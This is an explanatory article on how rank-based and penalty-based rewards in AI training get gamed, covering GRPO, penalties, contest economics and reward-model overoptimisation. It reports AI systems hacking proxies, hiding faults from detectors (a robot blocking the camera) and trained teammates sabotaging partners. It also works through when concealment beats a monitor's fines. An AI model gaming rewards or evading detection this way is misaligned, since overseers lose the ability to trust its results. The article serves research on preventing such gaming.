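# Gaming of rank-based and penalty-based reward signals in AI training

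## Reward signals built from ranks and penalties

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more common. Developers use this method in the later stages of building large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, after the models have learned to predict text.

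The reward in AI training is a number, and it often takes one of two forms. A rank-based signal depends on how an output compares with other outputs, regardless of how good it is on its own. A penalty-based signal subtracts reward when the output has a specified feature or the system drifts from a baseline. With either kind, the reward can rise while the work gets no better, or gets worse. Gaming means raising the reward without serving its purpose, and many papers call it reward hacking.

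### How training changes a policy

The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns each possible response y to a prompt x a probability, written π(y | x). A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training, usually a single reply for a chatbot and a long series of edits and test runs for a coding agent.

Each training step samples rollouts, scores them and updates the policy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a counsellor's replies to patients. At each step, the policy wrote 16 replies to each of 32 conversations, and a scoring model rated all 512. The run lasted 200 steps and used roughly 100,000 replies.

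The update depends on the advantage, the amount by which a rollout's reward exceeds a reference level. For each rollout, the algorithm computes the small change to the model's weights that would make that exact text more probable, then multiplies the change by the advantage. A positive advantage therefore makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, as Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *CoRPO*.

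The feedback is coarse. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to predict example text piece by piece, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works on whole responses. If every word of a reply shares one advantage, the update reinforces a verbal tic in a winning reply along with whatever made it win. The update also uses only the responses the policy samples, so a fault that never appears in them gets no score.

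### The proxy reward and the true objective

The true objective is what the designers want: sound proofs, say, or counselling that helps the patient. Nobody can measure that for each of 100,000 replies, so training raises a stand-in, the proxy reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that all the usual sources of reward are stand-ins:

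- A reward model is a separate model that researchers train on human or AI judgements so that it can score new outputs. It can pick up things that merely went along with approval, such as an authoritative tone.
- A judge is a language model whose verdict on an output serves as the reward or part of it. Its blind spots become places where the policy can collect reward cheaply.
- A program can compare the output with a known answer or run it through tests. This looks safest, but a check on the final answer gives the same mark to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

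A monitor is a detector that flags suspected gaming during training. The people running the training may use its flags to stop the run or to subtract from the reward.

The gap between the reward as written and the true objective is a specification failure, and it makes gaming possible. Experimenters detect gaming with a separate test kept out of training. In the counselling run, the reward model's score kept rising while results on MindEval, an external benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. A language model also scores MindEval, so the benchmark is itself a proxy, but Baldo and colleagues repeated the scoring with two other models and found a decline under both. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

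Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when such a thing is possible. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that a policy π collects under one reward function, and J₂(π) for the same quantity under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ such that

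J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy is better under one and worse under the other. If no such change exists, they are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, it is hackable with respect to the owner's reward, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner values those outcomes at 1 and 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because no choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is worse for the owner.

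Such lucky omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy's probabilities can be adjusted freely, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy does not help. Other unhackable pairs are guaranteed to exist only when the list of policies is finite, such as the robot's eight possible choices of rooms. Language models choose words by adjustable probabilities, so they seem closer to the first case, although the proof covers only finite environments.

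The paper itself describes this definition of hackability as "arguably too strict". The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but happen to do very well on the true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, and training on the proxy is very unlikely to find those. Hackability therefore shows only that hacking is possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares this definition with a looser one by Laidlaw and colleagues, which considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true objective than the reference policy does. If the reference is the model before training, a decline from a peak, as in the counselling run, would not make the proxy hackable unless the policy ended up below its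 starting point.

### What comparisons leave out

Reward models for open-ended tasks usually learn from pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 point gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 points gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

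Adding a constant c to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, because (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) equals r(A) − r(B). Scores of 2 and 1 therefore describe the human choices as well as scores of 12 and 11, or −8 and −9. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition and warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of usefulness.

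Preference comparisons contain no zero point. Suppose two answers to a medical question are both dangerous, and one is less so. The recorded preference trains the reward model to score the less dangerous answer higher, but does not indicate whether either is fit to give to a patient. An answer that scores 5 on one prompt is also not necessarily better than an answer that scores 3 on another, because the comparisons do not put the two scores on a common scale.

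### The least bad answer in a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, builds a comparison into the training step as well. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to save computing power. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, obtains its reference level from a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy, which learns to predict the reward. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of n responses to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments) and uses their average reward as the reference level:

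Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ).

The original formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.

Adding a constant to every score in the group makes no difference here either. *DeepSeekMath* presents this as a good fit, because a reward model trained on comparisons supplies relative scores and GRPO uses nothing else. But it also means that neither stage measures the policy against an absolute standard. For example, suppose a judge marks two groups of four attempted proofs out of 10, where any score below 6 means the proof contains a fatal error.

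| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak group, score | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak group, advantage | −1 | −1 | 0 | +2 | |
| Strong group, score | 7 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Strong group, advantage | −1 | −1 | 0 | +2 | |

All four proofs in the weak group are wrong, but the update still reinforces the fourth exactly as strongly as the perfect proof in the strong group. It also makes two sound proofs in the strong group less likely.

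Garg and colleagues expect the first problem to be common early in training and on hard tasks, where most rollouts fail and the average is low. They restore an absolute standard by keeping the reference level at or above the lowest score that counts as correct. With that floor at 6, the weak group's advantages become −5, −5, −4 and −2, so the update reinforces none of its rollouts. Someone has to choose the floor, though, and Garg and colleagues concede that the method applies precisely where the scores are poorly calibrated.

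The effect depends on graded scores. If a program awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a group of four wrong answers has a mean reward of 0, so all four advantages are 0 and the policy does not change, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes. A group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 gives the right answers an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5, as intended.

However, the small side rewards that developers often add for format or brevity can easily distort right-or-wrong scoring. *EFRame* (2025) points out that these rewards dominate the training signal when every answer in the group is wrong. If one of four wrong answers earns 0.1 for being short, the group's mean reward is 0.025 and the short answer gets an advantage of +0.075, so the policy learns to give shorter wrong answers.

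There is still a decent case for graded scores. A policy that never succeeds under right-or-wrong scoring learns nothing, and Verma advises using partial credit when the reward stays at zero. Whether this helps depends on what the marks measure. Reinforcing the proof that scored 4 is progress if it is closer to a correct proof, but if it earned its marks for tidy layout, training teaches the policy tidy layout.

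### Charging for a fault

The simplest penalised reward is

r′ = r − λh,

where r is the original reward, h is a flag that equals 1 when a detector finds the unwanted feature and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the deduction. Baldo and colleagues use this form with a sum over several flags and λ = 0.5. Every few steps a language model reads a sample of rollouts and writes descriptions of suspicious habits that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller model, the judge, then checks every new rollout against the list.

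The formula includes the judge's flag but not the fault itself. For example, two of three replies to a prompt might share a fault that raises their reward model scores. Both score 3, and the clean reply scores 2.7. The judge catches the fault in one reply and misses it in the other.

| | Fault, caught | Fault, missed | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward before the penalty | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Advantage before the penalty | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
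| Reward after the penalty | 2.5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Advantage after the penalty | −0.23 | +0.27 | −0.03 |

The penalty makes the update discourage the fault that the judge caught and nearly stops it from suppressing the clean reply. But because the deduction lowers the group's average, it also more than doubles how strongly the update reinforces the fault that the judge missed.

The system also cannot penalise a behaviour until it has a flag for it. In the counselling task, without penalties, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With the penalty system running, the share grew in the same way until the list included a penalty that explicitly covered the habit. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can act only on behaviour that already shows in the policy's output.

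Another common penalty needs no list of faults. It charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before the training began. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, write as an average over outputs y that the policy π itself produces:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

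If each output has the same probability under both models, each ratio is 1 and each logarithm is 0, so the divergence is 0. Suppose the reference model gives two possible answers 50% each and the policy has moved to 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training maximises the average reward minus β times this quantity, where β sets the strength of the penalty; *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. The penalty applies to both improvement and gaming, since the formula measures only how far the probabilities have moved.

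### Proxy gaming, narrowed effort and concealment

These signals fail in overlapping ways that call for different remedies. The most obvious is proxy gaming, where a system raises its score without doing the task. Skalse and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which the trained boat circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course.

Narrowed effort means concentrating on what earns reward, or on a few habits that have worked, and neglecting everything else. Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write short stories using only a reward model's score. By the end of training, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. Any one of those stories might be good, so a judge that reads them one at a time has no reason to object.

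Concealment is a change, intended or not, that makes a fault harder to notice without removing it. In an early case, again from Skalse and colleagues, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which led the reward model to reward it wrongly. In the three-reply example above, the update favours the reply whose fault the judge missed. If something about the wording made the judge miss it, that wording will become more common.

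Concealment also makes the flag count less reliable as evidence, because the count falls just as much when the policy hides a fault as when the fault disappears. Distinguishing the two requires a measurement that isn't part of the reward, which in the counselling experiment is MindEval. Over the last 50 steps, the policy with penalties averaged 3.84 on MindEval, compared with 3.39 for the policy without them. With a different scoring model, the averages were 4.05 and 3.59.

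## What the economics of contests and fines predicts

Economists have worked out how people respond to ranks and penalties, such as promotions for the best of several candidates and fines for polluters. Their models make fairly definite predictions about when gaming appears and what makes it worse. Some of these predictions carry over to a policy in training, but others depend on foresight or on contact between rivals, which training often lacks.

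### Effort in a tournament

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) sets out the basic model of pay by rank. Two identical workers compete for two fixed prizes, which differ by W. Each worker produces μ + ε, where μ is the average output the worker aims for and ε is luck. Aiming for μ costs the worker C(μ), and each extra unit of μ costs more than the one before. The worker who produces more wins the larger prize, however small the margin.

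A worker who aims slightly higher gains W times the resulting increase in the chance of winning. That increase depends on g, the probability density of the difference between the two workers' luck. Because the workers are identical, they aim equally high in equilibrium, and each stops at the point where

C′(μ) = W g(0).

The left side is the cost of one more unit of output. On the right, g(0) is the density of the difference in luck at zero. It is high when luck varies little, and a small extra effort is then more likely to decide who wins.

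If each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), or about 0.28/σ. Suppose the cost is μ²/2, so that C′(μ) = μ. With a prize gap of 10 and σ = 1, both workers choose a μ of about 2.8. Doubling the gap doubles μ, and doubling σ halves it. Prizes of 110 and 100 produce the same effort as prizes of 10 and 0, just as adding a constant to every score leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

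Lazear and Rosen show that if workers are indifferent to risk, paying them by rank with the right gap between prizes produces exactly the same effort as an efficient payment per unit of output.

### Why ranks cancel shared luck

Ranks have a real advantage when something outside the workers' control affects them all. Suppose a recession, or a strict supervisor, changes both workers' measured output by the same amount ρ. The comparison between them is then

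(μ₁ + ε₁ + ρ) − (μ₂ + ε₂ + ρ) = (μ₁ − μ₂) + (ε₁ − ε₂),

and ρ has disappeared. The price is that each worker's result now depends on the rival's luck as well. If individual luck has variance σ² and shared luck has variance τ², a payment based on output carries noise of σ² + τ², while a comparison carries 2σ². The comparison is therefore less noisy only if shared luck varies more than individual luck.

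Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, proved a more general version for workers who dislike risk. The best individual contracts beat the best tournament when there is no shared luck, but the tournament does better when shared luck varies widely enough. With enough contestants, the tournament does as well as individual contracts written by an employer who can observe the shared luck, because a worker's rank in a large group is a very accurate guide to what that worker contributed.

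In training, the difficulty of a prompt is a form of shared luck. A hard prompt lowers the score of every answer in a GRPO group, and a judge may mark one subject more strictly than another. Subtracting the group average removes both effects, but not a bias that affects only some of the answers. If a judge adds a point for a confident tone, a confident answer keeps that advantage over a hesitant one. Gaming relies on biases of this kind, so the fact that ranks filter out shared noise does not show that they protect against gaming.

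### Sabotage

A contestant can also win by making the rival do worse. Only the difference between the two outputs counts, so lowering the rival's output by one unit improves the chance of winning as much as raising one's own by one unit. In the equation above, both are worth W g(0). A wider prize gap therefore encourages both hard work and sabotage, but the employer benefits only from the hard work.

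Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, concluded that firms that pay workers by relative performance should compress their pay scales somewhat, because smaller pay gaps reduce uncooperative behaviour. Smaller gaps also reduce productive effort. How far a firm should compress pay depends on how easily its workers can damage each other's results. Engineers who share a codebase, for example, can do so much more easily than salespeople in separate regions.

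### Prizes skewed to the top

Contestants who cannot harm each other may still spend effort raising their own scores in ways that nobody values. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models contests such as hiring tests and data-science competitions. Each contestant divides effort between creative work, which the organiser wants and which yields more for able people, and mechanistic work, such as trying thousands of settings for a standard program. The organiser sees only the score, which mechanistic work raises for anyone. AI tools make mechanistic work more productive.

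They use the term "performance manipulation" for when contestants respond to competition by doing more mechanistic work, but no more creative work, than they would without prizes. They describe it as the human counterpart of reward hacking. In their model, low-ability contestants do this and high-ability contestants do not.

Concentrating prizes more heavily at the top reduces the range of contestants who manipulate. This follows from diminishing returns, even though stronger incentives usually make gaming worse. For example, successive hours of mechanistic work might earn a contestant 5, 4, 3 and 2 points, while a first hour of creative work would earn 2.5. If the prizes justify only three hours of effort, the contestant spends all three on mechanistic work. If steeper prizes justify a fourth hour, the contestant spends it on creative work. The contestant still does the three hours of mechanistic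 work, so the model does not predict that steeper prizes eliminate it.

"More skewed" here means that each step up in rank pays at least as much extra as it did before. Prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0 are more skewed than prizes of 6, 5, 4 and 3, because the steps are 2, 1 and 3 instead of 1, 1 and 1. Giving all 13 to the winner is not more skewed in this sense, because second place would then pay no more than last place. The result therefore does not support moving a fixed budget to the top.

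Qiu and colleagues tested other parts of the model on 28 Kaggle data-science competitions. Expert coders used about 0.4 more creative techniques per competition than other contestants, but the groups did not clearly differ in their use of mechanistic techniques. A language model counted the techniques. Only 63.2% of its "creative" labels matched a stronger model's, so the researchers used the stronger model's labels where the two differed. These tests compare contestants rather than prize schemes, so they do not directly test the prediction about skewed prizes.

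The advice conflicts with Lazear's because contestants in the 2026 model cannot interfere with each other's work, so wider gaps between prizes cannot lead to sabotage.

### Work that does not count

Creative work raises the score in that model, but Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider jobs in which some of the work does not affect pay at all. For example, a programmer might earn a bonus for each test the code passes but nothing for keeping the code readable.

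A simplified version shows the mechanism. Let x be effort on passing tests and z be effort on readability. The programmer earns a bonus of b per unit of x, and gets satisfaction worth 1 per unit of z from pride in the work. Total effort costs

x²/2 + z²/2 + xz/2.

Because of the last term, work on one task makes the other more tiring. The programmer adds effort to each task until the gain from one more unit of effort equals its cost, so b = x + z/2 and 1 = z + x/2. Solving these gives x = (4b − 2)/3 and z = (4 − 2b)/3.

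| Bonus per unit of test work | Effort on tests | Effort on readability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

Total effort doubles from the first row to the last, while effort on readability falls to zero. An employer who cares enough about readability would do better with a small bonus or none. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer their model partly to explain why firms pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output.

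A stronger incentive can bring out more of the valued work if that work earns some score, but draws effort away from it if the work earns none. This difference explains the disagreement with the contest model.

A policy has something like a fixed budget of probability. The probabilities of all its possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so reinforcing one kind of response makes others less likely. The story-writing model that put "galactic" into almost everything was not rewarded for variety, and researchers have measured a similar loss of variety in training for mathematical reasoning.

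### When a fine deters cheating

Suppose a task pays a reward of 1 for success. An honest attempt succeeds with probability q. Cheating always looks like success, but a detector catches it with probability d, and a caught cheat loses the reward and pays a fine F. The average payoffs are

honest attempt: q

cheating: (1 − d) − dF.

Cheating fails to pay when the second is smaller than the first, which rearranges to

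F > ((1 − d) − q)/d.

The table gives the smallest fine that removes the profit from cheating, for tasks of different difficulty.

| Detection rate d | Honest success 60% | Honest success 20% | Honest success 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | none needed | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | none needed | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, lowering the detection rate from 70% to 20% raises the fine needed to deter cheating from about 0.14 to 3, a factor of 21. The increase is this large because the cheater keeps the reward more often and is fined less often. When the detector catches at least 80% of cheating, losing the reward is enough to deter it.

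A training run usually applies the same fine to easy and hard prompts, and a fine that suits the average prompt is too small for the hardest ones. Cheating should therefore persist longest on prompts where the policy has little chance of succeeding honestly, much as manipulation in the 2026 contest model comes from contestants of low ability.

Under some penalties, such as r′ = r − λh, a caught cheat keeps the original reward and loses λ. The deduction must then also offset that reward, so λ must exceed (1 − q)/d, which is always 1 more than the fine in the table. At a detection rate d of 0.2 and an honest success rate q of 20%, λ must exceed 4.

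False alarms raise the price further. If the detector also flags a share f of honest attempts, and treats them as it treats cheats, the condition becomes

F > ((1 − d) − q(1 − f))/(d − f),

provided that d is larger than f. Take q = 0.2 and d = 0.2 again. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, the necessary fine rises from 3 to 6.2. If it flags honest attempts as often as cheats, no fine works, however large.

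### Fines and concealment

Designers usually fix the fine before training starts, but the detection rate can change as the policy changes. For a given fine, cheating has a higher average payoff than honest work whenever d is below (1 − q)/(1 + F). Suppose designers measure detection at 0.7 and choose a fine of 0.5, more than three times the minimum needed to deter cheating at that rate. Cheating then has an average payoff of −0.05, compared with 0.2 for honest work. If the policy drifts towards cheats that the detector catches only 20% of the time, the average payoff from cheating rises to 0.7. Even a moderate drop in detection, from 0.7 to below about 0.53, would make cheating more rewarding than honest work.

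Arun Malik's 1990 article *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* argues that when offenders can put effort into not getting caught, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one, because it can also lead them to put more effort into avoidance. This is a reason for caution about relying on larger fines, even though raising a fine costs nothing and better detectors cost money.

The formula for the payoff from cheating also shows that a larger fine makes hiding more valuable to anyone the fine does not deter. Lowering the detection rate by one percentage point raises that payoff by 0.01 × (1 + F), which is 0.015 when the fine F is 0.5 and 0.04 when it is 3.

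A large fine can still deter cheating if it is set for the lowest detection rate that hiding can achieve. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, a fine of 3 is enough as long as the detection rate stays above 20%. If hiding could reduce detection to 5%, the fine would have to exceed 15. Designers rarely know the lowest rate in advance, because it depends on cheats that the policy has not yet produced.

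### A policy is not a worker

A fine can deter people who have only read about it, but it changes a policy only after the policy has sampled a cheat and the detector has flagged it. As cheating becomes rarer, training therefore produces fewer of the examples that would suppress it further. Training text or instructions that mention monitors may also change a language model's behavior, but the training method does not depend on this.

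The size of the fine may not affect the policy update either, because GRPO's original formula divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 15 honest attempts in a group of 16 rollouts fail and score 0, and the last one cheats, the cheating rollout gets the same advantage whether the fine leaves it with a reward of 0.9 or 0.1.

- If the detector misses the cheat, it scores 1. Its advantage after the division is √15, or about +3.9.
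- If the detector catches it, it scores −F. Its advantage is about −3.9, whether F is 0.1 or 100, because a larger fine increases the standard deviation in proportion.

The average advantage from cheating in such a group is 3.9 × (1 − 2d), which is positive whenever the detector catches fewer than half the cheats, however large the fine. Without the division, the average advantage is 15/16 × [(1 − d) − dF], and the economists' condition for a task with no honest success applies again. This example is extreme, and groups with several cheats or some honest successes behave differently, but hard prompts with occasional cheating look roughly like it.

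Sabotage seems to have no counterpart in an ordinary GRPO group. All the answers come from one policy, which samples them separately, so no answer can affect another. The policy also wouldn't benefit from producing a bad answer to make the others look good, because the update would make the bad answer less likely. That protection disappears if rollouts share files or a machine, or if the training involves several systems that act on each other.

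### An objective that rewarded sabotage

Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, studied a case of the multi-agent kind. Their aim was to train an agent that cooperates well with unfamiliar partners. Each round, a second system generates a new practice partner, or teammate, that exposes the agent's weaknesses. A natural reward for the teammate is the agent's regret:

regret = (teammate's result with its best possible partner) − (teammate's result with the agent).

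Ideally, the teammate finds a sensible way of playing that the agent has not yet learned. But because regret is relative, the teammate can also increase it by ruining the game whenever the agent is its partner.

The team built a small game to test for this. Two players choose H, T or S in each of five rounds. They earn 1 point if both choose H or both choose T, and nothing if one chooses H and the other T. If either player chooses S, for sabotage, they lose a point and the game ends.

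Suppose the agent opens with T and then switches to H. A teammate that always plays H earns 5 points with its best partner and 4 with the agent, so the regret is 1. Another teammate plays H until the first mismatch and then plays S. It also earns 5 with its best partner, which never triggers S, but its total with the agent is −1. The regret is 6, so the objective favours the teammate that sabotages the agent.

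Requiring the teammate to be competent from the start of the game does not solve the problem, because both teammates score 5 points and pass. ROTATE also measures regret and competence from positions that arise in play with the agent. After an opening mismatch, the best possible partner could still earn 4 points with the first teammate, but would lose a point with the saboteur whatever it did. With the saboteur, the gap between the best partner and the agent is therefore zero at that position, and the saboteur loses the bonus for competence.

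In the experiment, teammates trained on regret from the start of the game chose S with a probability close to 1 in more than a third of the 341 possible positions. With the ROTATE objective, the probability was close to zero in all of them. The comparison covers three training runs of a toy game in which sabotage is a labelled action, so it is better evidence that the incentive exists than of how common such behaviour would be elsewhere.

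Wang and colleagues define sabotage as a property of the objective, because the behaviour alone can be ambiguous. They describe a robot cook in a narrow kitchen that shuts down for the rest of the session if anyone comes too close. The robot might have learned this from an objective that puts safety first, or from a regret objective, because shutting down hurts only the partners it is supposed to make look bad.

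They also tested ROTATE on a foraging game and five kitchen layouts, using partners the agent had not trained with. ROTATE had the highest average score on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, a kitchen in which each cook can prepare meals alone, the best method was training with teammates whose only goal was to minimise the agent's score. That method came last on the foraging game and on a kitchen that forces the cooks to cooperate.

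## Reward models learned from human comparisons

In the economists' models, the payment rule is given, whereas developers have to fit a reward model to a limited sample of human comparisons. They then use it to score responses unlike any in that sample. How much errors in those scores distort training depends on the data, the size of the reward model and how strongly developers optimize the policy for a high score.

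### Optimising against a stand-in for people

By 2022, researchers had often seen policies get worse while their reward model scores rose. They had rarely measured the decline carefully, because each measurement required many new human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of the human judges.

The "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest as a test set. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters for a proxy's score and computed the gold model's score for its responses.

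They did this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The picked responses differ from the policy's ordinary ones by a KL divergence of

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 0 when n is 1 and about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

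### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the original policy and the optimised one, and R(d) the average gain in gold score. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score improves early on, and β sets how strongly further movement reduces the gain. Their values depend on the optimisation method and the proxy reward model.

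With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the best-of-n curve gives these gains:

| Responses to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Reinforcement learning also moves the policy much further, however, so this doesn't make it safer. Its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas best-of-n's grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much two methods have optimised.

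The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up to n = 60,000. The other formula is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very start of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted this second formula to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d did about as well. So the rise and fall seems to be general, but the logarithm in the formula may not be.

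### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy explains part of the shortfall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. A response with a high proxy score is then partly good and partly lucky, and the expected gain in gold score is

proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, each point gained on the proxy raises the gold score by half a point. Under this model, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

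Gao and colleagues explain the fall by pointing to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score length highly. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, and the extra length is useless or harmful. They expect failures of this kind to account for most of β.

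In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxies had a smaller β, while α under reinforcement learning hardly changed. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although they caution that this could depend on their settings. Theorems about such penalties also rest on assumptions.

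A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same.

The gold model is a proxy for people, and people can also be misled by the models they judge. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy picked "a sponge" from 10 responses (gold score 0.48), a description of a tornado from 100 (−0.34), and a pothole from 30,000 (0.55). The gold model therefore scored the pothole higher than the sponge.

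### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The argument treats responses as draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, so the data give no basis for choosing among the rest. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log N) standard deviations, which grows very slowly with N. The KL divergence, K, limits the gain in a similar way. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving the policy further adds no gain and risks overoptimisation.

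Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, raising the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, whereas M explained 57.1%. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and the two fits were statistically distinguishable only for the larger proxies. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%. The experiments reweighted or selected responses from a fixed policy, and did not test the formula on a policy in training or on human preferences.

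### Ensembles of reward models

A cheaper idea than collecting far more data is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons. The models differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and in the order of the data. The researchers tried three ways of combining the scores:

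- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which is a penalty for disagreement.

An invented example with λ = 0.5 shows the difference.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad, overrated by four models | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

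The mean prefers the second response to the sound one, and the two cautious rules do not. All three rules prefer the third response.

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model setup and, in some runs, flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation there, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate it, which clearly lowered performance.

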